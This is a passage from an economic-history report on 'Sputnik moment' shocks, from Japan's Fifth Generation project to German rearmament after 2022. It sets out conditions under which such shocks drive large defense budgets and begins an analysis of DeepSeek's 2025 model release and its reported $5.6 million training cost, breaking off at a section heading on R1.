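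### How the phrase spread

The Hudson Institute's *The Sputnik Moment*, which grew out of work for the Navy office in charge of strategic missiles, finds that no true Sputnik moment has occurred since 1957. It explains that the phrase first meant the launch itself and later came to mean a country's discovery that it is behind in a contest it thought it was winning.

*Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes the habit of declaring a "Sputnik moment" every few years, usually after another country reaches a technical milestone. It suggests keeping the term for cases where the United States is ahead but hides it, or where the public overreacts and so makes useful programs possible. The second meaning is close to how politicians use the phrase, often when they ask for money.

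In late 2010, for example, members of the Obama administration were seeking support for clean energy. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* quotes Energy Secretary Steven Chu warning that China and other countries were "moving aggressively to capture the lead" in wind power, nuclear reactors and fast trains. The phrase "Sputnik moment" was still in use in 2025, five months after the DeepSeek alarm, when ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* asked a panel to consider everything from quantum computing to flying cars.

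### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, or $417 million according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

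The loudest American warning came from a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, which argued that Japan was about to dominate artificial intelligence, another American invention. Congress took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing program at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that began as ARPA after Sputnik, and Battista urged him to spend substantially more.

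Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, show that the officials who designed the American response to Japan were less worried than Congress was. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that microchips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers underused. In September 1982 he drafted a six-year program costing $648 million to $730 million, on top of existing research, and cited competition with Japan to justify the amount. But when Kahn, Cooper and others visited Japan, they concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. Cooper still used the argument, and later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

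*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's published plan, made a military case. It described a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Enemy pilots learned to approach in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and the radar aimed at the middle of the group until it had lost all four planes. Reprogramming it took several days. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises, and it promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

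Congress approved the program in December 1983, but the money soon fell behind the plan. The table uses figures from Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Original plan ($m) | Money available ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| **Total** | **545** | **406** |

The program got about three-quarters of what its designers had planned for these years. Part of the 1985 gap came from the Pentagon moving some chip research to its new missile defense office. The larger gap in 1986 followed general cuts to reduce the federal deficit, including those under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985. DARPA's new leaders also cared more about anti-tank weapons and a proposed aerospace plane. Alarm about Japan had helped start the program, but within two years that alarm no longer protected its budget.

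Over ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. That was a large sum for computer science, but the $104 million available in FY1986 was only about 0.04 percent of that year's defense outlays of roughly $273 billion.

Neither country got the thinking machines it had hoped for. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, according to a New York Times report reproduced by San José State University. The American program did better with parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, and with some narrow applications. One system for the Navy's Pacific Fleet took 90 minutes to do work that took the staff about 15 hours.

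Japan had announced its project to the world, so the threat was visible and its source was clear. But it threatened American companies first and the armed forces only indirectly. Kahn's draft was a ready plan by the time alarm in Congress peaked in 1983, but it also helped keep the response small because it proposed a research program for a limited number of laboratories. Even Battista's "substantially higher" figure would have meant millions of dollars rather than billions.

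### SEMATECH

Japan's success in microchips was a more solid reason for worry, because American companies were already losing sales. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the American share of the world market for chip-making equipment fell from 75 percent to 40 percent during the 1980s. In 1987, 14 American companies formed SEMATECH, a joint venture to improve chip manufacturing. Congress provided $100 million a year for five years. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the member companies paid at least half of SEMATECH's annual budget.

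SEMATECH also had a military justification, since the Pentagon did not want to depend on foreign chips, and Congress funded it through DARPA. By 1992 American equipment makers had 53 percent of the world market and Japanese makers 38 percent. The National Research Council gives SEMATECH some credit but points out that demand had also shifted toward microprocessors, where American companies were strong.

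The federal share of SEMATECH and the extra money for Strategic Computing totaled about $1.5 billion over a decade. That total understates the American reaction, because much of it was private or cost the government nothing. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research venture founded in 1983, spent $60 million to $70 million of its members' money in 1985. Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures in 1984. When a threat is commercial, companies have their own reasons to respond, and a government can help them without a large appropriation.

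### Obama's speech and the budget cuts of 2011

In December 2010 President Obama told students at a community college in North Carolina that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back." He used the phrase again in his State of the Union address on January 25, 2011, when he asked for more investment in research, clean energy, education and infrastructure. In the same speech he proposed freezing annual domestic spending for five years.

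No specific event had caused alarm. The Nation's *The 'Sputnik Moment' That Wasn't* objected that no rival was aiming a terrifying new weapon at the United States, and that the country's economic troubles came from a financial crash that better technology would not fix. It described the Sputnik theme as a way to win applause from both parties, a month after Republicans had taken control of the House.

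The public was worried about China. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Will Obama's 'Sputnik moment' fly?" cites a January 2011 poll in which almost half of Americans named China as the world's leading economic power and only 31 percent named the United States, although China's economy was about a third the size of America's. But this worry had grown over several years and pointed to no obvious program. Many large American companies had also invested heavily in China and were likely to resist policies that endangered their business there.

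In Pacific Standard's *Obama's Sputnik Analogy Still on the Pad*, the historian Clayton Koppes stresses the lack of a military purpose. During the Cold War, he says, a president could nearly always expand the government by appealing to defense, which made it easy to win support for NASA and the 1958 education act. He also thinks solar panels lack the glamour of space flight.

After the speech, Congress cut spending instead of increasing it. In April 2011 it cut about $38 billion from that year's appropriations. In August it passed the Budget Control Act, which capped annual appropriations for a decade and set up further automatic cuts. CBO estimated that the act would reduce deficits by at least $2.1 trillion over ten years. The government spent less on research and development in FY2013 than in FY2010.

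The United States had plenty of spare capacity in 2011, as it had in the recession of 1958, and its leaders again chose not to use much of it. About 9 percent of the labor force was unemployed, and by the autumn the Treasury could borrow for ten years at around 2 percent. The Los Angeles Times contrasts a budget surplus of $2.6 billion in 1957 with a deficit of nearly $1.5 trillion in 2011. The deficit mattered a great deal politically, because many voters had just elected representatives who promised cuts, but it is less convincing as economic evidence that the country could not afford to spend more.

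### China's hypersonic test

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a new weapon that summer. A rocket carried a glider most of the way around the earth, and the glider then flew toward a target in China at more than five times the speed of sound. An ordinary long-range missile follows a predictable arc, and American radars mostly watch the northern routes such missiles would take. The new weapon could approach over the South Pole and change course on the way down. China's foreign ministry said the country had tested a reusable spacecraft.

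General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not know whether this was quite a Sputnik moment but thought it was "very close to that." He was the most senior person to raise the alarm, and he did not name a sum of money when he did.

Before the report, the Pentagon had asked for $3.8 billion for hypersonic research in FY2022, up from $3.2 billion the year before. Its next request was $4.7 billion. If the request would have grown by another $600 million anyway, the news accounts for about $300 million of the increase. In its FY2022 appropriation, Congress also added $550 million for missile-tracking satellites, a program the Pentagon had already started. Together, the $300 million and the $550 million are around 0.1 percent of the annual defense budget.

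By early September 2021, more than a month before the story appeared, the armed services committees of both houses had voted to add about $25 billion to President Biden's FY2022 defense request. Congress later authorized an increase of about that size. It provided much more money for missile defense in 2025, including about $25 billion for President Trump's Golden Dome program. The change of president explains that timing better than a test four years earlier, although hypersonic weapons were one of the program's justifications.

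Unlike the Japanese computers, the Chinese test was plainly a military threat, and few American officials believed China's claim that it had tested a spacecraft. Existing research programs could have taken more money. The most likely reason for the weak response is that the weapon barely changed what China could do to the United States. American missile defenses were built to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea, and a large Chinese attack with ordinary missiles would already have overwhelmed them. The public also couldn't observe the test for itself, as it could when Sputnik passed overhead sending out beeps. Americans learned of the Chinese test from a newspaper story based on unnamed officials.

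### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

China is supposed to have had its own Sputnik moment in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one at the board game Go. Lee was one of the best players in the world. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030.

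The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, although he emphasized AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 more than its match against Lee Sedol. Two professors who had advised the government on its plan told the New York Times that the Lee Sedol match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

The order of events shows that Chinese officials were promoting AI before the match:

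| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy lists AI as one of 11 priority areas |
| March 9–15, 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| March 16, 2016 | The legislature approves a five-year plan that mentions AI |
| May 2016 | Four government agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| Summer 2016 | The government lists 15 major science projects for 2030, with none devoted to AI as a whole |
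| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI, including a research strategy |
| Early 2017 | China adds AI as a sixteenth major project |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo plays Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its national AI plan |

The five-year plan came one day after the last game in Seoul, so its drafters must have included AI beforehand. The May plan probably grew out of the 2015 policy. But the summer list suggests AI was still not a top priority several months after the match, and something changed that by early 2017. The American reports fit this timing at least as well as AlphaGo does, and Chinese planners paid close attention to them. The match against Ke Jie came too late to have caused the plan. Chinese authorities also blocked live broadcasts of it, which would be odd if they had wanted to rouse the public.

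AlphaGo probably helped existing supporters of an AI program win over senior politicians, and it may have made the final plan more ambitious. There is little sign that it started the planning.

It is hard to tell how much money followed. The 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan in 2030, but these targets did not commit the government to any spending. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated China's public spending on AI research in 2018 at $2 billion to $8.4 billion. They did not estimate how much of it would have happened without the plan, let alone without the match.

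Hundreds of millions of people could watch AlphaGo win, and it was clear who had built it. The win threatened nobody, though some Chinese military officers saw it as a sign that computers might soon help commanders make decisions in war. Its effect depended mostly on officials already having draft plans to promote.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine and German rearmament

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Three days later, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Germany would create a €100 billion fund for its armed forces and spend more than 2 percent of GDP on defense. His government had inherited plans for a defense budget of about €50 billion in 2022 and slightly less in later years. Spread over five years, the fund would raise those budgets by about 40 percent.

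Germany could have borrowed more, since its public debt was low for a large rich country, but a constitutional rule called the debt brake limited the federal government's underlying deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP. Scholz needed a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to exempt the fund from this rule, and he got it in June 2022 with votes from the opposition.

Germany also had something close to a ready plan. German press reports said that during the coalition talks of autumn 2021, the defense ministry had proposed a €102 billion special fund for major equipment. The parties did not adopt it then. The armed forces also had a long list of overdue purchases, including a replacement for the aging aircraft that would carry American nuclear bombs in a war.

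The government was still slow to spend the money. It spent almost nothing from the fund in 2022 and only about €6 billion in 2023, because officials had to negotiate contracts and factories had little spare capacity. The table shows the amounts budgeted rather than spent.

| Year | Regular defense budget (€bn) | Special fund (€bn) | Total (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.9 | 0 | 46.9 |
| 2022 | 50.4 | 0 | 50.4 |
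| 2024 | 52.0 | 19.8 | 71.8 |
| 2025 | 62.4 | 24.1 | 86.5 |
| 2026 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 108.2 |

The 2026 total is 2.3 times the 2021 budget, though prices rose by roughly a fifth in between. In its 2025 medium-term plan, the government called for about €153 billion in 2029, or around 3.5 percent of GDP.

Most of the planned growth after 2025 depends on a second change to the constitution. In March 2025 parliament exempted defense spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt brake. In an economy of about €4.5 trillion, only the first €45 billion or so a year counts toward the borrowing limit, and the government can borrow for everything above that. The exemption also covers intelligence services, civil protection and aid to countries under attack.

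The immediate cause of this change was that Germans had begun to doubt that America would protect them. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, announced the proposal on March 4, 2025. That was four days after President Trump's public quarrel with Ukraine's president in the White House and one day after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. The doubt would have been much less alarming without a war in Europe, so the 2022 invasion also contributed to the rise to 2029, but it did not cause all of it.

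Other European countries also spent more. The European Defence Agency puts defense spending by EU members at €218 billion in 2021 and €343 billion in 2024, and expected €381 billion in 2025. Countries near Russia generally raised spending the most. Poland's rose from a little over 2 percent of GDP in 2021 to about 4.5 percent in 2025, while Spain's stayed well below 2 percent until 2025. This is good evidence that fear of Russia drove the increases. In June 2025, under strong pressure from Trump, NATO members also set a goal of 3.5 percent of GDP for core defense by 2035, plus 1.5 percent for related spending such as infrastructure.

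The threat in 2022 was military, visible all day on television and phones, and clearly Russia's doing. Much of this was also true in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, yet Germany raised defense spending only from about 1.2 percent of GDP to about 1.5 percent over the next seven years. In 2014 many Germans could still believe that Russia's aims were limited and that trade would restrain it. The attack on Kyiv made that belief very hard to hold, much as the invasion of South Korea had changed American views of what Moscow was willing to do.

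## What separated the shocks that moved budgets from those that did not?

In the first three months of the Korean War, expected defense spending over the next four years rose by about a quarter of one year's GDP. After Sputnik, it rose by about 2 percent of GDP. The best single explanation for such gaps is what officials believed a rival might soon do by force, and whether their existing forces could cope with it. Ready plans, spare capacity and the president's wishes affected how fast the money was spent and what it bought more than they affected the amount.

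### The five shocks on one scale

Dollar figures from 1940 and 1957 are hard to compare because GDP more than quadrupled in between, so the table divides each of Ramey's entries by the Commerce Department's GDP figure for the year of the shock. Her entries also cover different numbers of future years, so the last two columns recalculate each one over four years.

| Shock | Entry ($bn) | Years counted | GDP ($bn) | Entry (% of GDP) | Over four years ($bn) | Over four years (% of GDP) |
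|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of France, 1940 | 31.6 | 4 | 103 | 31 | 26 | 25 |
| Late 1941, including Pearl Harbor | 97.0 | 4 | 129 | 75 | 97 | 75 |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | −2.0 | 1 | 272 | −1 | −8 | −3 |
| Invasion of South Korea, 1950 | 179.4 | 10 | 300 | 60 | 77 | 26 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | 10.3 | 4 | 474 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Each of these percentages is several years of extra spending divided by a single year's GDP. Korea's 26 percent comes to 6 or 7 percent of GDP a year, and Sputnik's 2 percent to about half a percent a year.

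The four-year figure for France leaves out the $2 billion a year that people already expected, and the one for the Soviet bomb assumes that Truman's lower ceiling would last.

For Korea, Ramey's averages of forecasts from the summer of 1950 put defense spending at $28.7 billion, $38.0 billion, $38.8 billion and $34.7 billion over the first four fiscal years. People had previously expected $15 billion a year. Discounted at 2.3 percent, the increases total about $77 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, the invasion of South Korea and the fall of France raised expected spending by almost the same amount, although the Korean increase was nearly six times as large in dollars.

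The $77 billion is probably too low for a comparison with Sputnik. It averages July's forecasts with September's much higher ones, while the Sputnik entry uses only forecasts from the second half of its quarter. The late-September forecasts alone give about $109 billion over four years, or 36 percent of GDP. The four-year limit also leaves out the spending people expected in later years, which matters because a lasting rise is bigger news than a brief one. As a share of GDP, the Korean shock was 12 times as large as Sputnik on the strictest comparison and about 27 times as large with the original forecast horizons.

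Pearl Harbor probably caused only a quarter to a half of the 1941 entry, or roughly 20 to 40 percent of GDP. Even after that correction, three of the five events moved expected spending by about a fifth of GDP or more, and the other two hardly moved it or came before a cut.

### Nine more cases

Five events are too few to test anything, and people remember most of them because so much followed them. Ramey's worksheets also cover many other threats and wars. None of the entries below extends more than seven years ahead.

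| Event | Entry ($bn) | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US entry into the First World War, spring 1917 | 18.1 | 30 |
| Outbreak of war in Europe, September 1939 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Suez crisis and Soviet invasion of Hungary, autumn 1956 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Berlin crisis, summer 1961 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | none | 0 |
| Escalation in Vietnam, summer 1965 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Carter's build-up, early 1980 | 169.1 | 5.9 |
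| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, late 1990 | 112.1 | 1.9 |
| September 11 attacks, late 2001 and early 2002 | 393.4 | 3.7 |

President Carter had promised the 1980 increase before Soviet troops went into Afghanistan, so the figure does not measure the effect of the invasion. He was responding to several years of worry about Soviet arms, and partly to senators who disliked his arms control treaty with Moscow. Measured over four years instead of five, the figure falls to about $120 billion, or 4 percent of GDP.

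The Kuwait figure measures defense cuts that people stopped expecting. Ramey estimates that before the invasion they expected to save $250 billion on defense over five years as the Cold War ended, and that afterward they expected to save only $120 billion. For the breakup of the Soviet Union a year later, she entered the Kuwait figure again with a minus sign.

### Does it take open fighting?

American troops were in combat, or about to be, in three of the four largest cases. The exception was the fall of France in June 1940, when expected spending rose by a quarter of GDP even though no American troops were fighting and Congress had no plan to send any.

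Many outbreaks of fighting have also had little effect on expected spending. When Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939, expected American defense spending rose by less than 1 percent of GDP. In the autumn of 1956, Soviet tanks crushed a revolt in Hungary while Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. Business Week reported that the extra cost to the Pentagon from the Middle East would be too small to measure. Even a war involving American troops can add little to expected spending at first. In August 1965 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked for $1.7 billion for Vietnam, while Senator Richard Russell predicted that the war could easily cost an extra $10 billion to $12 billion. Ramey chose an estimate between such figures, and it is still a slightly smaller share of GDP than her estimate for Sputnik. Expected spending on Vietnam then rose in steps as the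 war grew.

Open fighting is therefore neither necessary nor enough, though no large surge has happened without a major war going on somewhere.

### Plans, idle capacity and willing presidents

A ready plan helps a government act quickly, as the Victory Program did in December 1941. The Pentagon also had a spending request pending when the September 11 attacks came. By August 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked for $55 billion more for the coming year, the White House had cut that to $33 billion, and Business Week thought it far from certain that he would get even that. Eleven days after the attacks, the New York Times expected Congress to approve the $33 billion with little dissent. This older request makes up about a third of Ramey's entry for that quarter.

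The Korean War suggests that a shock can move budgets without a ready plan, because NSC-68 contained no cost estimates and the first funding requests were improvised. Having a plan also seems not to be enough, since the Gaither report was costed and well timed but only partly adopted.

Idle capacity explains 1940 well, when the country had millions of unemployed workers, but it explains the other cases poorly. The Soviet bomb came near the end of a recession and Sputnik near the start of one, and neither led to a large build-up. The economy had much less slack in the summer of 1950, and by September Business Week was warning that military orders would force cuts in civilian production by the winter. Spare capacity makes a mobilization easier to sustain because the rest of the economy has to give up less, but governments that were frightened enough have found the resources without it.

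A president who wants to spend also makes some difference. Kennedy took office wanting stronger conventional forces, and Ramey estimated that expected spending rose by $7.7 billion, or about 1.4 percent of GDP, in early 1961 without a new foreign crisis. But much larger increases have come under presidents who had hoped to avoid them. Truman was still looking for savings a month before the invasion of South Korea. Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to cut defense by as much as $7 billion, but a little over three years later he proposed raising it by $19 billion in a single year. In mid-June 1940 even Roosevelt, who had been asking for more arms since 1938, thought $5 billion was enough for the time being, but within a week Business Week was predicting $10 billion a year.

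Eisenhower is the best example of a reluctant president holding spending down. He succeeded in 1957, when the evidence of danger was debatable. Truman was also reluctant, but he gave way after an attack that his own advisers could not dismiss.

### Visible threats and things to buy

Almost every event in the two tables, including the small ones, was public, and Americans knew within days which country or group was responsible. Since this was true in nearly every case, it can't explain why some events led to large budget increases and others did not.

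Sputnik is the clearest evidence that a shock's visibility is not enough to produce a large surge in spending. The sinking of the British liner Lusitania in May 1915 is further evidence. A German submarine killed 128 Americans, but Ramey records no shock until the autumn, when President Wilson proposed an extra $1 billion for defense over five years. That was about 2 percent of national output, close to the figure for Sputnik. A large surge may still need a clear culprit, since all four large ones had one, but there is no good historical test because Congress has never faced a grave attack whose attacker stayed unknown for months.

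The last possible factor is whether there was something useful for money to buy. In 1940 the country needed planes, tanks and ships, and factories could make them. During the Cuban missile crisis there was little to buy because the Navy already had the ships for a blockade, and Business Week expected only a minor effect on spending even if the blockade lasted a year. But having something to buy is not enough on its own. In 1957 money could have bought the shelters the Gaither panel proposed, and Eisenhower chose not to build them.

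The response to September 11 suggests that purchases need not match the threat. In early 2002 President Bush asked for $48 billion more for the Pentagon in the next fiscal year, and only $10 billion of that was a reserve for fighting wars. Much of the rest went to ordinary military budgets that had little to do with stopping hijackers armed with knives. Governments under pressure to act spend on what they already know how to buy, so the need for matching purchases limits the size of a response more than it determines whether there is one.

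### Fear of an attack that existing forces could not meet

In the large cases, an act of force also changed people's estimate of what the rival would do soon, and officials thought they needed forces at least twice as large to deal with it. In September 1939, according to Business Week, businesses were preparing for a long war. By May 1940 the German army was overrunning a force that most Americans had expected to hold it for years. Army officers told Congress that Germany had put 25 to 40 percent of its energies into armaments for six years, and the magazine concluded that the United States would need a vast outlay to draw level. In July 1950 Business Week called Korea a warning of what could happen at any time in any Asian country on the Soviet border.

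The shocks that moved budgets little each lacked one of these two elements. The Soviet bomb and Sputnik showed what the Soviet Union could do, but neither was a use of force, and in November 1957 Business Week still judged that "the West would have an advantage in a showdown." The Soviet Union did use force in Hungary in 1956, but inside its own bloc, and by that December the magazine was describing Moscow as in its worst trouble since Hitler's invasion. Iraq used force and the Taliban sheltered people who did, but neither could hold out against the American military for long, so the wars against them did not require doubling it.

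The Cuban missile crisis is harder to fit into this pattern, because officials feared a nuclear war within days. The crisis ended in two weeks, and the United States handled it with the forces it already had. Extra money takes a year or more to turn into weapons, so there is little reason to spend it on a danger that passes sooner.

The moon program also counts against this explanation. Congress readily accepted the plan, although nobody thought the Soviet Union would attack from the moon. But its first four years would have cost about 2 percent of GDP, roughly the same as the increase after Sputnik and a small fraction of the increase for the Korean War. Injured prestige and general worry have been enough to produce increases of that size, and one about twice as large in 1980, but never one of 20 percent.

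A harder objection to answer is that Sputnik had little effect because military spending was already high. It was under 2 percent of GDP before France fell, about 5 percent before Korea and close to 10 percent before Sputnik, so the country had less need to increase it in 1957. This is probably part of the explanation. But spending was just as low when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb as it was nine months later when North Korea attacked, and only the attack led to a large increase. The objection also doesn't explain late 1941, when expected military spending rose by 75 percent of GDP even though the build-up was already enormous.

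### Three theories of crisis and government

Scholars have written more about why spending stays high after a crisis than about why it jumps. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman called their explanation the displacement effect. They argued that in quiet times voters have a fairly fixed idea of how much tax they can bear, which holds spending down even when they want more public services. A war makes them accept taxes they previously thought intolerable. Once they are used to paying, the government can keep collecting the money and spend it on other things. War also creates new expenses, such as pensions and interest on debt.

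Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income*, put British government spending at 12 percent of national output in 1905, 24 percent in 1923 and 37 percent in 1955. Spending peaked in each world war, then settled at a higher level than before. *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories* (1961), another chapter of the same study, concludes that population, prices, employment and the direct costs of war do not fully account for these lasting increases. American taxes followed a similar pattern. Federal receipts rose from about 7 percent of GDP in FY1940 to about 14 percent in FY1950, before the Korean build-up began.

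The same British figures include a counterexample. Spending rose from 11 percent of output in 1792 to 29 percent in 1814, near the end of the wars with Napoleon, but was back at 11 percent by 1841. Peacock and Wiseman explain that governments of the time believed in keeping spending as low as possible and worked to undo the effects of the war. Displacement therefore depends on what voters and ministers want from the state. Some of the later growth also happened in peacetime. Almost half of the rise in the British share between 1928 and 1955 had taken place by 1938, although rearmament accounts for some of that.

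*Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis* (Henry and Olekalns, 2010) tested the idea on British data going back to 1836. It found four dates at which the ratio of spending to GDP shifted in a way that its earlier behavior would not predict. Two of these breaks coincided with major social upheavals, which partly supports the hypothesis, but something else must explain the other two.

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which focuses more on the government's powers than on its budget. He argued that in a crisis the public demands action, and officials prefer to hide the cost by drafting soldiers and controlling prices instead of raising taxes to pay the full price of everything they use. When the crisis ends, they give up some of these powers but keep others, and people who have lived with the new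 arrangements come to see them as normal. If he is right, budget figures such as Ramey's understate a mobilization, because drafting a soldier or closing a car plant costs the Treasury less than it costs the country.

Some budget evidence supports him. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, find war-related ratchets around the Second World War in spending on veterans and in transfers such as pensions and relief. In January 1943, Business Week predicted that government budgets would "never get back to comfortable prewar levels." Defense spending alone was $18.2 billion in 1947, over ten times the figure for FY1940.

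Defense spending does fall when a rival disappears, however. Ramey estimates that after the Berlin Wall fell, people expected cuts worth $508 billion over ten years. Outlays fell from $304 billion in FY1989 to $266 billion in FY1996, and the drop was much larger after adjusting for inflation. Spending stayed high after the Korean War at least as much because the Soviet threat lasted as because Americans had grown used to paying for it.

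In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He described three mostly separate streams. In one, people notice problems. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or a new administration brings the three together, and it soon closes. People who have been promoting a proposal try to attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent.

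Kingdon based his theory on 247 interviews about health and transportation policy in the late 1970s, so he had no evidence on wars or defense budgets. His account still fits the 1958 education act and Rumsfeld's $33 billion very well. It explains the size of budget increases less well. In late 1957 the Gaither panel had a problem, a proposal and a worried Congress, and a historian who knew only this would have predicted a far larger increase. It is also easy to say after the fact that a window was open. Kingdon's theory is most useful for guessing which programs will get money once it is available.

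### What so few cases can prove

Three of the five famous shocks were large. There are ten ways to pick three cases out of five, so a condition that held in exactly three of them would match the large ones by chance one time in ten. Someone who tries six unrelated conditions of this kind has a 47 percent chance that at least one will fit perfectly. Adding the nine other cases makes a chance match much less likely, because four of the fourteen were large and there are 1,001 ways to pick four cases out of fourteen. These odds still understate the risk of a false match, since anyone who words a condition after looking at the cases can make it fit.

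The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians write books about the shocks that changed budgets and the rest are forgotten. In March 1939 Germany took over what remained of the Czech lands, American stock prices fell 9 percent within weeks, and many brokers became convinced that war was coming. Ramey found no change in expected defense spending, and hardly anyone now lists the event among America's threat shocks. A proper test would first list alarms using something other than budgets, such as falls in stock prices or errors in intelligence estimates, and then look up what the government spent. Ramey's worksheets are better than a list of famous events because they include quarters when nothing happened, but she too was looking for news about spending.

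The cases are also all American, and in most of those after 1945 the rival was the Soviet Union. Some cases influenced later ones. The Soviet bomb may have helped cause the Korean War, which left Eisenhower with the large military that made Sputnik less frightening. Germany's rearmament after 2022 is a useful check from outside the United States, although the rival was again Moscow. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to far more German spending than years of warnings about Russian weapons had.

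The negative findings can still hold, because one well-documented exception is enough to show that a condition is not strictly required, however few cases there are. Korea shows that a government can mobilize without a costed plan, and the fall of France shows that it can do so without its own troops fighting. The positive finding about fear of attack has weaker statistical support, but the timing of the forecasts in 1949 and 1950 also supports it.

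### Conditions for a large response

A large response means expected extra spending that totals at least 20 percent of one year's GDP over four years, or about 5 percent of GDP a year. All four conditions below held in 1917, 1940, late 1941 and 1950. At least one failed in each of the other ten cases, and none of those responses exceeded about 6 percent of a year's GDP. The conditions were drawn from the same cases they explain, so they are a reasonable guide to a new event, including an AI capability shock, but not a law. To avoid circular reasoning, evidence for the first three should come from intelligence reports, private records and public statements, not from the size of the budget that followed.

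1. A rival has used force, or something that was holding it back has collapsed, and officials expect further attacks within about three years. A test, a launch or a display of skill does not count by itself.
2. Officials believe that existing forces would fail against this rival, and that the country needs forces about twice as large.
3. The head of government shares that belief. Alarm in Congress and the press is not enough if the president privately thinks the danger exaggerated.
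4. Within about three years, money can buy a large part of what officials think they need, in quantities that could absorb 5 percent of GDP a year.

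## Was DeepSeek's release a comparable shock, and what did the United States do about it?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that matched one of the best American models on many tests. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and American investors and politicians spoke of a Sputnik moment. The federal government responded mostly with bans, export rules and plans. The money that came with them was at most about 0.02 percent of GDP, and DeepSeek probably caused little of it.

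### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in late December 2024. V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions and write computer code. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word. In this design, called a mixture of experts, part of the model consists of many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, which saves a great deal of computing.

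*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training V3 from the hours the chips ran, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The company later estimated the cost of R1, a model it built on V3, in the same way.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
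| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: additional training | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek's staff stated, their earlier research and test runs. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, repeated press reports in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that January that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. That is some 180 times the published training cost.

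Many people compared the $5.6 million, the cost of one training run, with the entire budgets of American companies that were spending billions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He had an interest in making a competitor look less impressive, but he was right to compare the cost of one training run with that of another.

The published figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

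### How R1 compared with OpenAI's o1

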